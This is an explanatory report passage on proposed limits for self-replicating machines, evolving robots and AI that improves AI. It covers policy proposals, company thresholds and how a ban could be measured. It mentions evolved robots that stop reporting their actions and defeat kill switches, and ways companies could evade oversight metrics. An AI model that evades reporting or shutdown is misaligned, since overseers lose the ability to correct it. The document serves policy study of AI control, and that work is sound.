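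Jacobstein acknowledged that a skilled and determined adversary could get round most built-in controls. He suggested an "immune system" of defensive machines to find and disable dangerous ones. Some of the defensive machines might also have to replicate, within built-in limits, to respond fast enough. He also recognised that an attacker might reprogram the defences to attack each other, as in an autoimmune disease.

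### Machines that cannot copy themselves alone

Designers can also make machines that need something from people in order to reproduce. In a broadcast design, each machine has the equipment to build a copy of itself but not the instructions. A transmitter sends the instructions in encrypted form, and when an operator switches it off, every machine stops reproducing, including any that have escaped. The designers would also have to prevent the machines from recording the instructions and reusing them.

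In a vitamin design, the machine needs an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. Designers create this dependence deliberately, whereas space factories would have depended on "vitamin parts" out of necessity. If each copy needs one milligram of a synthetic compound and the manufacturer has supplied 10 grams, the machines can make at most 10,000 copies, however fast they work. The limit holds as long as they can't make the compound, take more of it without permission or evolve to do without it.

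Freitas and Merkle believe that these two designs almost eliminate the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. They also point out that products rarely need to reproduce. A factory could make tiny medical machines under controlled conditions, and a doctor could inject them and remove them afterwards. Without copying equipment, the machines would be smaller, simpler and better at their job.

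In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that even the factories don't need machines that can copy themselves on their own. As Jacobstein summarises the idea, specialised tools would make tiny parts, and other tools would join these into larger and larger parts until the product was finished. Each tool would do one job and depend on the rest of the factory, so a tool taken out of the factory would be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket.

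The best reply to the fear of accidental gray goo is probably that a company that wanted cheap products would have no reason to build a self-contained replicator. Such a machine has to carry everything it needs to build another, so it would be more complicated and less efficient than a factory of specialised tools. Drexler later said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In 2004, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators. Somebody could still build a replicator as a weapon, if one is possible at all.

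The argument is less reassuring about full-sized robots. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device with both the equipment and the instructions to build others like itself. In an industrial explosion, no single robot would need to meet that definition. Mines, chip plants and robot factories could double in number together, each depending on the others, and would probably comply with every Foresight rule about replicators.

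### Controlling robots that evolve

In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues extend these concerns to ordinary-sized robots that reproduce and evolve. Each robot would have a digital specification that works like DNA. A computer would mix the specifications of two successful robots, or randomly alter one, and machines would build the offspring. People would design the process but not the robots it produced. Eiben and colleagues think such robots could do significant harm even if they were no more intelligent than an animal, especially if many of them cooperated.

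They describe three hazards. Robots could multiply until they used up local energy, space or materials. They could become good at their task in a way that harms people, for example by taking houses apart for the stone. Or they could become so capable and dependable that they arranged people's lives, as parents do for a child. This would not physically harm anyone, but people would lose some freedom to make their own decisions.

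The main proposal is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility run by people. The staff could limit the number of new robots, test each one before releasing it and shut down reproduction with a "kill switch". If the facility built at most 20 robots a day and each lasted 100 days, there could never be more than 2,000 at once, however successful they were. The staff could also examine a new robot's specification and delete it before anyone built the robot.

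This should be fairly easy to enforce with the technology Eiben and colleagues describe. Their 3D printers could make body parts but not processors, batteries, sensors or motors, so a robot could reproduce only if somebody supplied these. The researchers expect printers to be able to make them eventually. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce outside the facility, but suggest controlling the supply of an essential ingredient as a precaution, as in the vitamin design.

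Limiting the number of robots does little to prevent bad behavior, since 2,000 of them could still take apart many houses. To address this, Eiben and colleagues suggest computer models that predict where the robots' evolution is heading, and built-in values that discourage them from taking risky actions. Both are less dependable than a locked factory. The researchers admit that nobody can yet predict the evolution of real robots, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Evolution could also change the built-in values, so staff would have to test every new robot for them. Robots might also evolve to stop reporting what they do, so Eiben and colleagues want each one to carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

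People's feelings could also weaken the controls. If some robots had big eyes or made appealing sounds, people might give them extra energy and hesitate to switch them off, so those features would spread. Some people might see the robots as a form of life and object to the kill switch on moral grounds. Eiben and colleagues treat this as a real ethical question and accept that it could limit people's control.

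Iida, the head of the Cambridge laboratory that built the "mother" robot, was more confident. In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, he argued that evolving robots will always stay within human control because engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how each piece works. This is easy to believe of his own robots, which had no sensors, as Eiben and colleagues note, and existed only one at a time. But some of the mother's designs surprised even him and his colleagues. Engineers can understand every step of a process and still not know what it will produce, so his "always" is too strong.

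Iida also thought that AI able to design future versions of itself would need careful monitoring, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Most of the hazards involve machines that didn't exist when either side wrote. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots that could reproduce and evolve largely by themselves to appear within about a decade. Nitschke and Eiben wrote that real robots did not seem able to do this as of 2022.

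### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010, two British research councils held a meeting of experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science, who wrote five rules for robotics. In *Principles of robotics* (2017), Boden, Bryson and colleagues object that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people. They regard robots as tools, and so place the duties on the people who design, sell and use them.

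Under their rules, people should not design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and be safe and secure. Their makers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. This rule would help with Eiben's appealing robots if a company had designed the appeal on purpose. People should also be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

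None of the five rules covers reproduction, but the last would still apply to a robot built by another robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a public register like the one Britain keeps for cars. If a company's robot built a second robot, which built a third, and the third damaged a parked car, the car's owner could look up the third robot in the register, find the company's name and claim compensation. The company and a customer might share the blame if the customer had modified one of the robots.

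This approach has a practical advantage over Clarke's Procreation Law. A court can make a company pay, which gives the company a reason to check what its robots build, whereas a robot that breaks Clarke's law is by definition no longer controlled by its rules. But compensation comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale that Drexler imagined.

People are also harder to blame for something they couldn't foresee. Boden and colleagues hold that one or more people are always responsible for what a robot does. Eiben and colleagues are less sure how far the designers of an evolving system can answer for its effects several generations later. They want at least one person to understand how the process works and why it matters morally, but they admit that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough. If regulators required this understanding before a project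 could start, they would have to forbid such projects for now.

None of these rules is law. Clarke's was part of a thought experiment, Joy's was an appeal to researchers, and compliance with the Foresight guidelines is voluntary. Boden and colleagues wrote that they did not intend theirs as "hard-and-fast laws". The British standard BS 8611 includes them, but it is a guide to ethical design. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that mentioned self-replicating machines, but only to provide for a study of whether they needed standards or guidelines.

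Ordinary product-safety rules can apply to a robot, whoever or whatever built it. Jacobstein hoped the Foresight guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce, with certified laboratories, surprise inspections and heavy penalties. He also warned that overly strict rules could lead people to do the research in secret.

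## Limits proposed for AI that improves AI

None of the rules for robots became law, and the people who wrote them mostly addressed engineers. People who want to limit AI that improves AI have appealed to governments and a few companies. Their proposals range from requiring a person's approval to prison sentences of 20 years, and several use nearly the same words for quite different acts.

A variation on the earlier example of an imaginary company helps to tell them apart. The company's AI system rewrites the program that trains its models, so the next model will be ready in six months instead of twelve. This time an engineer reads the rewrite, runs some tests and approves it, so a person still makes the decision.

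### Control and approval by people

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

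The imaginary company could comply by calling its engineer's tests strict, because the researchers at Asilomar didn't specify the measures or who would judge them. A company could also use the word "designed" to argue that the rule doesn't cover its system, because nobody designed it to improve itself. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude as a general assistant, but its engineers use it to write most of the company's code.

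Chinese and Western scientists wrote a stricter rule in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under this rule, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule also covers AI systems that create new ones of similar or greater ability, so a company can't avoid it by giving the successor a new name.

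The requirement for assistance matters because, if approval were enough, a chief executive could sign one document in January and let the machines work alone until December. Requiring assistance means people still have to do some of the work, though the scientists didn't say how much. The imaginary company would probably meet this requirement, since its engineer both tested and approved the rewrite.

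A rule that people must approve each rewrite an AI system proposes might not work for long. An engineer who needs two hours to check a rewrite can check about 20 a week. If the system proposes 2,000 a week, the company must either employ 100 such engineers or approve rewrites that nobody has read. The rule therefore limits the speed of self-improvement only if the people approving rewrites are allowed to take the time they need to check them.

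A later version of the rule is weaker. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. One of its examples is a ban on AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorization. The campaign credits this ban to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but its version drops the requirement for human assistance and adds the word "significantly". This wording would allow a fully automatic loop as long as somebody had authorised it.

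The organisers don't endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so it would be unfair to read too much into the wording. But self-improvement also seems to have become a lower priority. At six workshops in five countries, participants repeatedly raised the same six dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Self-improvement was not one of the six, though it could come under loss of control. In early September 2026, four months before the deadline, governments had agreed on nothing, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

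### Limits until self-improvement is safe

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter to governments and AI developers on 14 September 2026. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries where these companies are based to verify what the companies' AI systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and check their effects on human rights.

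Türk also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement, according to two groups that want one. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, writes that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. Neither UN News' own account of the letter, which Global Issues republished, nor the agency report in The Straits Times, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, mentions this request. It was probably one of many.

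Ten days later, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a group of civil society organisations asked governments, as their main request, to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap, making every other risk from AI harder to deal with. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed.

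Steve Omohundro, one of the individual signatories, had once called it a hopeless task to keep AI systems from improving themselves. This is compatible with the statement, because he was writing about what an AI system would try to do and the statement is about what companies do. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, also signed as an individual. According to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*, she argued at a conference AI Safety Connect held during the General Assembly that as AI replaces people in more parts of the process, it becomes extremely hard to make sure the system is pursuing the objective people want.

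The signatories complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn these limits into one common threshold that outsiders can verify. They also want an authority that can require developers to demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those used only internally. Covering internal systems would close a large gap, because a company can run a self-improvement loop on a model that no customer sees. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings independently, which METR could not fully do at Anthropic.

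But a limit could take several forms, such as a cap on the share of research that AI systems lead or on the speed at which models improve. Anthropic would have been just over a 25 percent cap on AI-led research in August 2026, when Claude's share was 26 percent by the company's own index. That autumn, by METR's main measurement, it would have been just under a cap set at twice the earlier pace of progress. The statement left the choice of limit to governments, which is sensible for a one-page appeal, but making that choice is most of the difficulty of writing the rule.

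### Prohibitions

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed a 20-year ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of its supporting measures would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. This is the closest of the prohibitions to the rule that machines must not improve their successors. The imaginary company would probably comply with this measure if an engineer reviewed every rewrite before it was used, but would violate it if it used the AI system's rewrites without review.

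On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It is the best-known proposed prohibition, though it doesn't mention self-improvement. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the signatories want the ban to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Hardin (2026), writing for the institute. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, said many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, which he contrasted with AI designed to replace people (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

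This ban covers a product, so it allows every step of self-improvement before the one that produces superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence begins at 100 on some scale, today's best model scores 20, and each model designs a successor 1.5 times as good. The successors score 30, 45, 67.5 and about 101. Building the first three is legal and building the fourth is a crime, but the company has to know this before it trains the fourth. If it expects the last gain to be between 1.3 and 1.7 times, the fourth model could score anything from 88 to 115. A careful company would stop after the third model, but a company in a race might assume a score near 88 and train the fourth.

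On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also cover the earlier steps by pausing all "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has written safety rules and set up a review process. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, defines the banned systems broadly to include any that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or have dangerous abilities such as defeating a shutdown command. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

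The announcement doesn't mention self-improvement either, but a pause on advanced development would stop the imaginary company's next model whether a person or a machine had rewritten the training program. A pause is simpler to enforce because an inspector would only have to establish that training took place. It would also stop work unrelated to AI improving AI, though how much depends on the definition of "advanced". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they made the announcement.

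Ro Khanna's planned ban on self-improving AI is narrower, because it would prohibit the process of self-improvement but not ordinary development. Its definition of "self-improving" would therefore need to exclude programmers' use of AI assistants.

### Keeping the option to slow down

Some people at AI companies want the world to be able to slow AI research, but to decide later whether to do so. Anthropic took this position in its June 2026 report on AI that builds itself, where it called full recursive self-improvement plausible but uncertain. The Future of Life Institute (2026) responded within days that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence".

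In July, researchers concerned about the same problem published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). One of their central concerns was that self-improvement and misalignment would make each other worse. When a company automates its research, it gives AI systems more autonomy, which may reveal faults that had stayed hidden.

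The letter is easier to sign than a call for a ban, because signers don't have to believe that anyone should slow down now. There is also a strong case for starting early. If the tools take two years to develop, governments that wait until they want to slow down will spend two years without them. But the proposal sets no conditions that would trigger a slowdown, so a government might never use the tools, however good they are, and the imaginary company could keep using its rewritten training program indefinitely.

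Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used nearly the same phrase as the title of his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to keep making progress but take the time to put safeguards in place, with outside evaluators, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Global Issues reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also called for responsible pacing of AI development when he opened the General Assembly's debate, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*.

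These endorsements commit the companies to little until somebody defines the pace. When Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, he asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) does not list a limit on self-improvement among his requests.

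### Oversight without a pause

Heads of government have so far preferred to ask for testing. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier AI. Its 22 original signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, but no American or Chinese leader. Three days later, civil society groups counted more than 27 signatories.

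*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

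So if an AI system crossed a threshold for self-improvement, the governments would meet. That is more than exists now, but a meeting takes time to arrange, and the leaders didn't say whether development would have to stop in the meantime. "Deployment" is also ambiguous. If it means releasing a model to customers, the imaginary company could use its untested model to design the next one, with no time limit.

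Emmanuel Macron, the French president, got some of the companies to sign the Paris Call for AI security on 9 November. Seven companies took part in the meeting, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed, the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but none of the three countries is on that list.

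According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers who signed promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and build ways to interrupt the systems. The evaluations are to cover scenarios in which people lose control. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter a lot here because a company's staff would probably be the first to notice its models improving each other too fast.

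A mechanism for interrupting an AI system stops a running model, but a company can still train the next one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties.

| Proposal | Date | What it limits | What would lift the limit | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22 | January 2017 | AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly, which needs strict controls | Not stated | No |
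| Beijing statement | March 2024 | AI that can copy or improve itself without people | Human approval and assistance, each time | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Superintelligence, and AI improving AI at machine speed | Planned to last 20 years | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (an example it gives) | September 2025 | AI that can copy or significantly improve itself | Explicit human authorization | No |
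| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | No |
| Khanna's planned bill | 2026 | Self-improving AI | Federal safeguards | If enacted |
| Anthropic's report | June 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the option to slow down | Does not apply | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for tools to slow automated AI development | Does not apply | No |
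| Sanders and Casar's bill | September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | The pause ends once a regulator has rules; the ban is permanent | If enacted |
| Türk's letter, as Brakel reports it | 14 September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Research that makes it safe | No |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 21 September 2026 | No development; asks for testing and incident reports | Does not apply | No |
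| Civil society statement | 24 September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement beyond a common threshold | The ability to do it safely | No |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | No development; promises evaluation and a way to interrupt systems | Does not apply | No |

More powerful signatories have asked for weaker limits. Scientists and campaigners have proposed bans, while presidents and prime ministers have proposed tests, perhaps because they would have to carry out what they sign.

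### The companies' own thresholds

In their published policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. All three policies cover the automation of AI research. The civil society groups want to build a common threshold from the companies' thresholds, so the differences between the companies' thresholds matter.

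| Company | Threshold | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Models that are harder to steal, and monitoring of all its own AI development |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | To halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
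| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and a review of the safety case |

The OpenAI entries come from the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entries from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

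A company that makes a year's worth of progress in 17 weeks has tripled its pace. If AI is the cause, the company is well past Anthropic's threshold, which is equivalent to a year's progress in 26 weeks. It is probably also past Google DeepMind's first threshold, depending on what "substantially" means. But it is well short of OpenAI's "Critical" definition, which would require a year's progress in about ten weeks. One policy would therefore require the company to prepare for a serious danger, while another would allow it to carry on more or less as usual.

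OpenAI is the only one of the three that promises to halt on reaching one of these thresholds, but the promise applies to the highest threshold in the table, and OpenAI would decide for itself when to start again. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, which requires better security. Better security makes it harder to steal the model and start another self-improvement loop elsewhere, but it does much less to limit the loop OpenAI is deliberately running.

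METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold, but the only consequences so far are plans for security and monitoring. In 2023 the company made a stronger promise, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Sanders and Casar quote this promise alongside similar ones from OpenAI and Meta, and present their bill as a way to make the companies keep them.

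The companies have good reasons besides self-interest to set high thresholds. Useful, harmless tools would cross a low threshold, and staff would soon treat it as a formality. Companies also know more than anyone else about which measurements are meaningful. But each company can rewrite its own policy, and a company close to its threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold is too low.

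### The European code

European law comes closest to making any of these limits compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and lets the European Commission fine those that don't. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

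The code's chapter on safety and security lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess. When developers look for sources of risk, they must consider whether a model can copy or improve itself and whether it can automate AI research. Each developer then defines its own risk levels, decides which are acceptable, and agrees to go ahead only if the model's risks are within those levels.

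For the imaginary company, this means paperwork and perhaps a delay. The code doesn't forbid the rewrite or set a maximum speed, so it has the same weakness as the companies' own policies, although a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a company outside Europe might be able to keep a model for its own research, use it to build several successors, and face questions only when it wanted to sell one of them in Europe. This is plausible, since unreleased models are behind much of Anthropic's acceleration.

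Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, is more optimistic about regional rules. He argues that companies will follow the strictest standard everywhere because training a separate version of a frontier model for each jurisdiction would cost too much. That is convincing for rules about the finished model but less so for rules about how a company does its research, because the company can move the research to another jurisdiction and sell the same model.

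Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required.

### The case for refusing limits

President Trump objects partly to who would decide the limits. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also objected to slowing AI development at all, saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He added that his government would watch the technology closely while trying to keep America's lead safely and responsibly.

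Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that he opposed a global regulator. He urged each government to build its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation limited to sharing best practices. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was milder, saying after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

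This argument has some merit, because a government with no experts of its own can't tell whether an international threshold makes sense, and a bad global rule is harder to fix than a bad national one. But sharing best practices doesn't reduce the incentive to race. Two countries that think self-improvement is dangerous, but fear the other will go first, can both follow excellent practices and still move faster than either wants.

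Other critics think people exaggerate the danger and benefit from doing so. In June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about recursive self-improvement, critics quoted by Daily Sabah called the warnings "fear-mongering" or a way to win over investors. OpenAI made this suspicion easier to believe by treating recursive self-improvement as a goal, with a date of March 2028. Axios describes a related view, that talk of catastrophe is a kind of advertising and distracts from what AI is already doing to people.

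A company can profit from a true warning, though, so a profit motive is little evidence against it. METR provides better evidence, since it measured a faster pace of research at Anthropic without being paid for it. Its finding supports the claim that AI research is speeding up, but not that catastrophe will follow, and critics are entitled to ask for separate evidence of that.

A pause would also harm patients if AI systems that improve AI would bring new treatments sooner. The British government, which supports cooperation on risks, mentions treatments for cancer and dementia among the benefits it expects from AI. The strength of this objection depends on whether such treatments need more capable AI or only better use of existing systems. Supporters of the superintelligence ban, like Aguirre, assume they mostly need the latter.

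Public opinion leans towards limits, although the polling is less clear than campaigners suggest. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, and 9 percent disagreed. On self-improvement, 76 percent agreed that AI systems must not be designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. The question combined all four prohibitions, and someone who cared only about the weapons would probably have agreed, so the result doesn't show that 76 percent support a ban on self-improvement.

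Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposed slowdown as a tactic to preserve American technological superiority, Newsbeast's *Προειδοποίηση για πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για τον άνθρωπο* reports, citing Reuters. The newspaper linked the proposal to his calls for tighter American export controls on China. China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation instead of confrontation, and its UN ambassador has called for stronger regulation, so the newspaper was objecting to this slowdown more than to limits in general.

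Whether a limit preserves the leader's advantage, as the newspaper feared, depends on the kind of limit. If a country is nine months behind the leader and both slow down to half their usual speed, the follower needs 18 months to reach the point where the leader is today, and the leader has moved on by then. But if both agree to stop at a fixed level of ability or automation that the leader has already reached, the follower can catch up in nine months while the leader waits. American companies have mostly talked about limiting pace, which favours whoever is ahead.

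## Whether a ban could be defined, checked and justified

Whatever kind of limit governments choose, someone has to word it so that a company knows what it may do and an inspector can tell whether the company complied. The literal rule, that machines must not build or improve machines, covers far more than most of its supporters want. It would forbid all of these:

- A factory robot assembles other robots from an engineer's drawings.
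- A chip-design program decides where to place the components of a new chip, which a data centre will use to train AI.
- An AI coding assistant writes part of a training program, and an engineer checks it.
- People choose a research question and decide how to score the answers. AI agents then design and run the experiments, and the company uses the best method in its next model.
- An AI system decides what its successor should be able to do, chooses the design and the data, starts the training run and judges the result.

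Banning the factory robot would only mean more work for people. Banning chip-design programs would end the production of modern chips, because nobody could place their billions of components by hand. Banning coding assistants would outlaw most of the code that Anthropic now merges.

The fear is about an AI system that plans and trains its successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

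A workable rule therefore has to allow the robot, the chip program and the coding assistant, and forbid the AI system that runs the whole process. The agents that run experiments are the hard case, because a company can move from there to full automation without any new technology. Its researchers might choose every question at first, and later pick one from ten that the agents suggest. After a few months, they might stop reading past the agents' first choice because they have found that it is usually fine.

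A ban could list the decisions that people must make, which might be what the next model should be able to do, how much compute to use on it, when to start training, and whether the result is good enough to use for further research. AI systems could do any amount of the other work. This seems more practical than limiting how much of the work AI systems can do, because an inspector can ask who made each of these decisions.

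A column from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, republished by Huxiu as *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026), has a more gradual scheme with five levels.

| Level | What the AI system does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and require outside tests |
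| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

The coding assistant is at level 1. AlphaEvolve, which searched for faster code with a fixed scoring program, is at level 2, and the Claude agents that designed their own alignment experiments are probably at level 3. The scheme's main advantage is that duties increase gradually, so a company has less to gain by arguing that its system is just below a threshold. But a company would still have to decide what counts as "most" of the research at level 4, a problem that a list of reserved decisions avoids.

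### Routine development and the missing "self"

The Institute for Security and Technology has an $875,000 grant to work on this boundary. The institute defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system becoming able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then using the improved version to make further improvements.

This definition works well for AlphaEvolve, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent without making Gemini meaningfully more capable. It works less well for coding assistants. Claude writes code that helps train a better Claude, which then writes more of the code, so Anthropic's daily work arguably meets both conditions even though people direct it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the institute, Jackson also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That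 is probably the more useful question, because the same model can be an assistant in one configuration and a research director in another.

Salvaggio complains that nobody has defined the "self", and this makes a law difficult to write. A company might have one model write training data, another write the code and a third choose the experiments. None of them improves itself, but together they produce a better version of all three. A ban on "self-improving AI" could miss this. A ban on AI systems that improve any AI system would cover it, but would also cover every coding assistant.

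The same ambiguity affects safeguards. One of the "gates" in Huxiu's scheme would stop a single system from proposing, judging and adopting the same change. A company could comply by having a second copy of the same model judge the change under different instructions, but that copy would probably miss the same faults as the first.

Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". This suggests a way to write the law without mentioning a "self". An inspector could ask which human judgement a company has replaced, what now takes its place, and how anyone would notice if the replacement were wrong. For example, if the company now uses a test score to choose which of 500 experiments to pursue, the inspector could have researchers examine 20 of the rejected ones.

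### Three possible thresholds

Governments also need a measurement to determine when a duty begins. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreement on which signals of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. The main candidates are the share of research that AI leads, how much AI speeds up research, and whether the work proceeds without human approval.

A company measures AI's share of its research by sorting tasks by who led them, as Anthropic does in its index, but the company decides what counts as a task. If AI leads 300 of its 1,000 tasks, the share is 30 percent. The company could meet a cap of 25 percent by having its staff record another 200 small jobs of their own, without changing anything the AI systems do. It could also name a researcher as the leader of work that he or she barely looked at.

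A count of compute would be harder to fake, since a data centre's software records which jobs used which chips. Sarma and colleagues point out that no company systematically reports how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work can mislead, because an AI system that fixes 1,000 bugs does less to remove people from control than one that decides when to start the next training run.

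The speed threshold comes closest to what people fear, and Anthropic already uses one. According to Hyperdimensional, a few days before METR's findings came out, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The statement is fairly strong evidence because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

But this threshold would work badly in court. METR's analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so each side in a dispute over a limit of two could cite a credible estimate. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. A company could also keep its measured speed down by testing its unreleased models less often, since those models raised the estimate.

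Even a correct measurement of speed doesn't show what caused it. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that companies have also enormously increased the compute used to run their models, which now do much of the coding, experiment design and analysis. A company that runs ten times as many AI assistants gets some of its acceleration from spending on chips. Whether that counts as speed gained from AI or from spending depends on the definition, and a company near the threshold would choose the one that suited it.

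Counting code doesn't solve the problem either, because a large increase in the code engineers merge could mean that AI is also doing more of their other work, or just that people are giving each change less attention.

Changes in speed also take a long time to detect. METR compared about a year of scores after October 2025 with the earlier period. If a company's AI systems took over its research in January, a similar method might not establish this until well into the next year, and by then the company could have trained several successors.

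Human approval is easier to observe because a company can keep a signed record of each important decision. It is also the only one of the three measures that directly distinguishes AI systems that run experiments for people from an AI system that runs the whole process. The obvious way to cheat is to sign without reading, or after reading only a summary that an AI system wrote.

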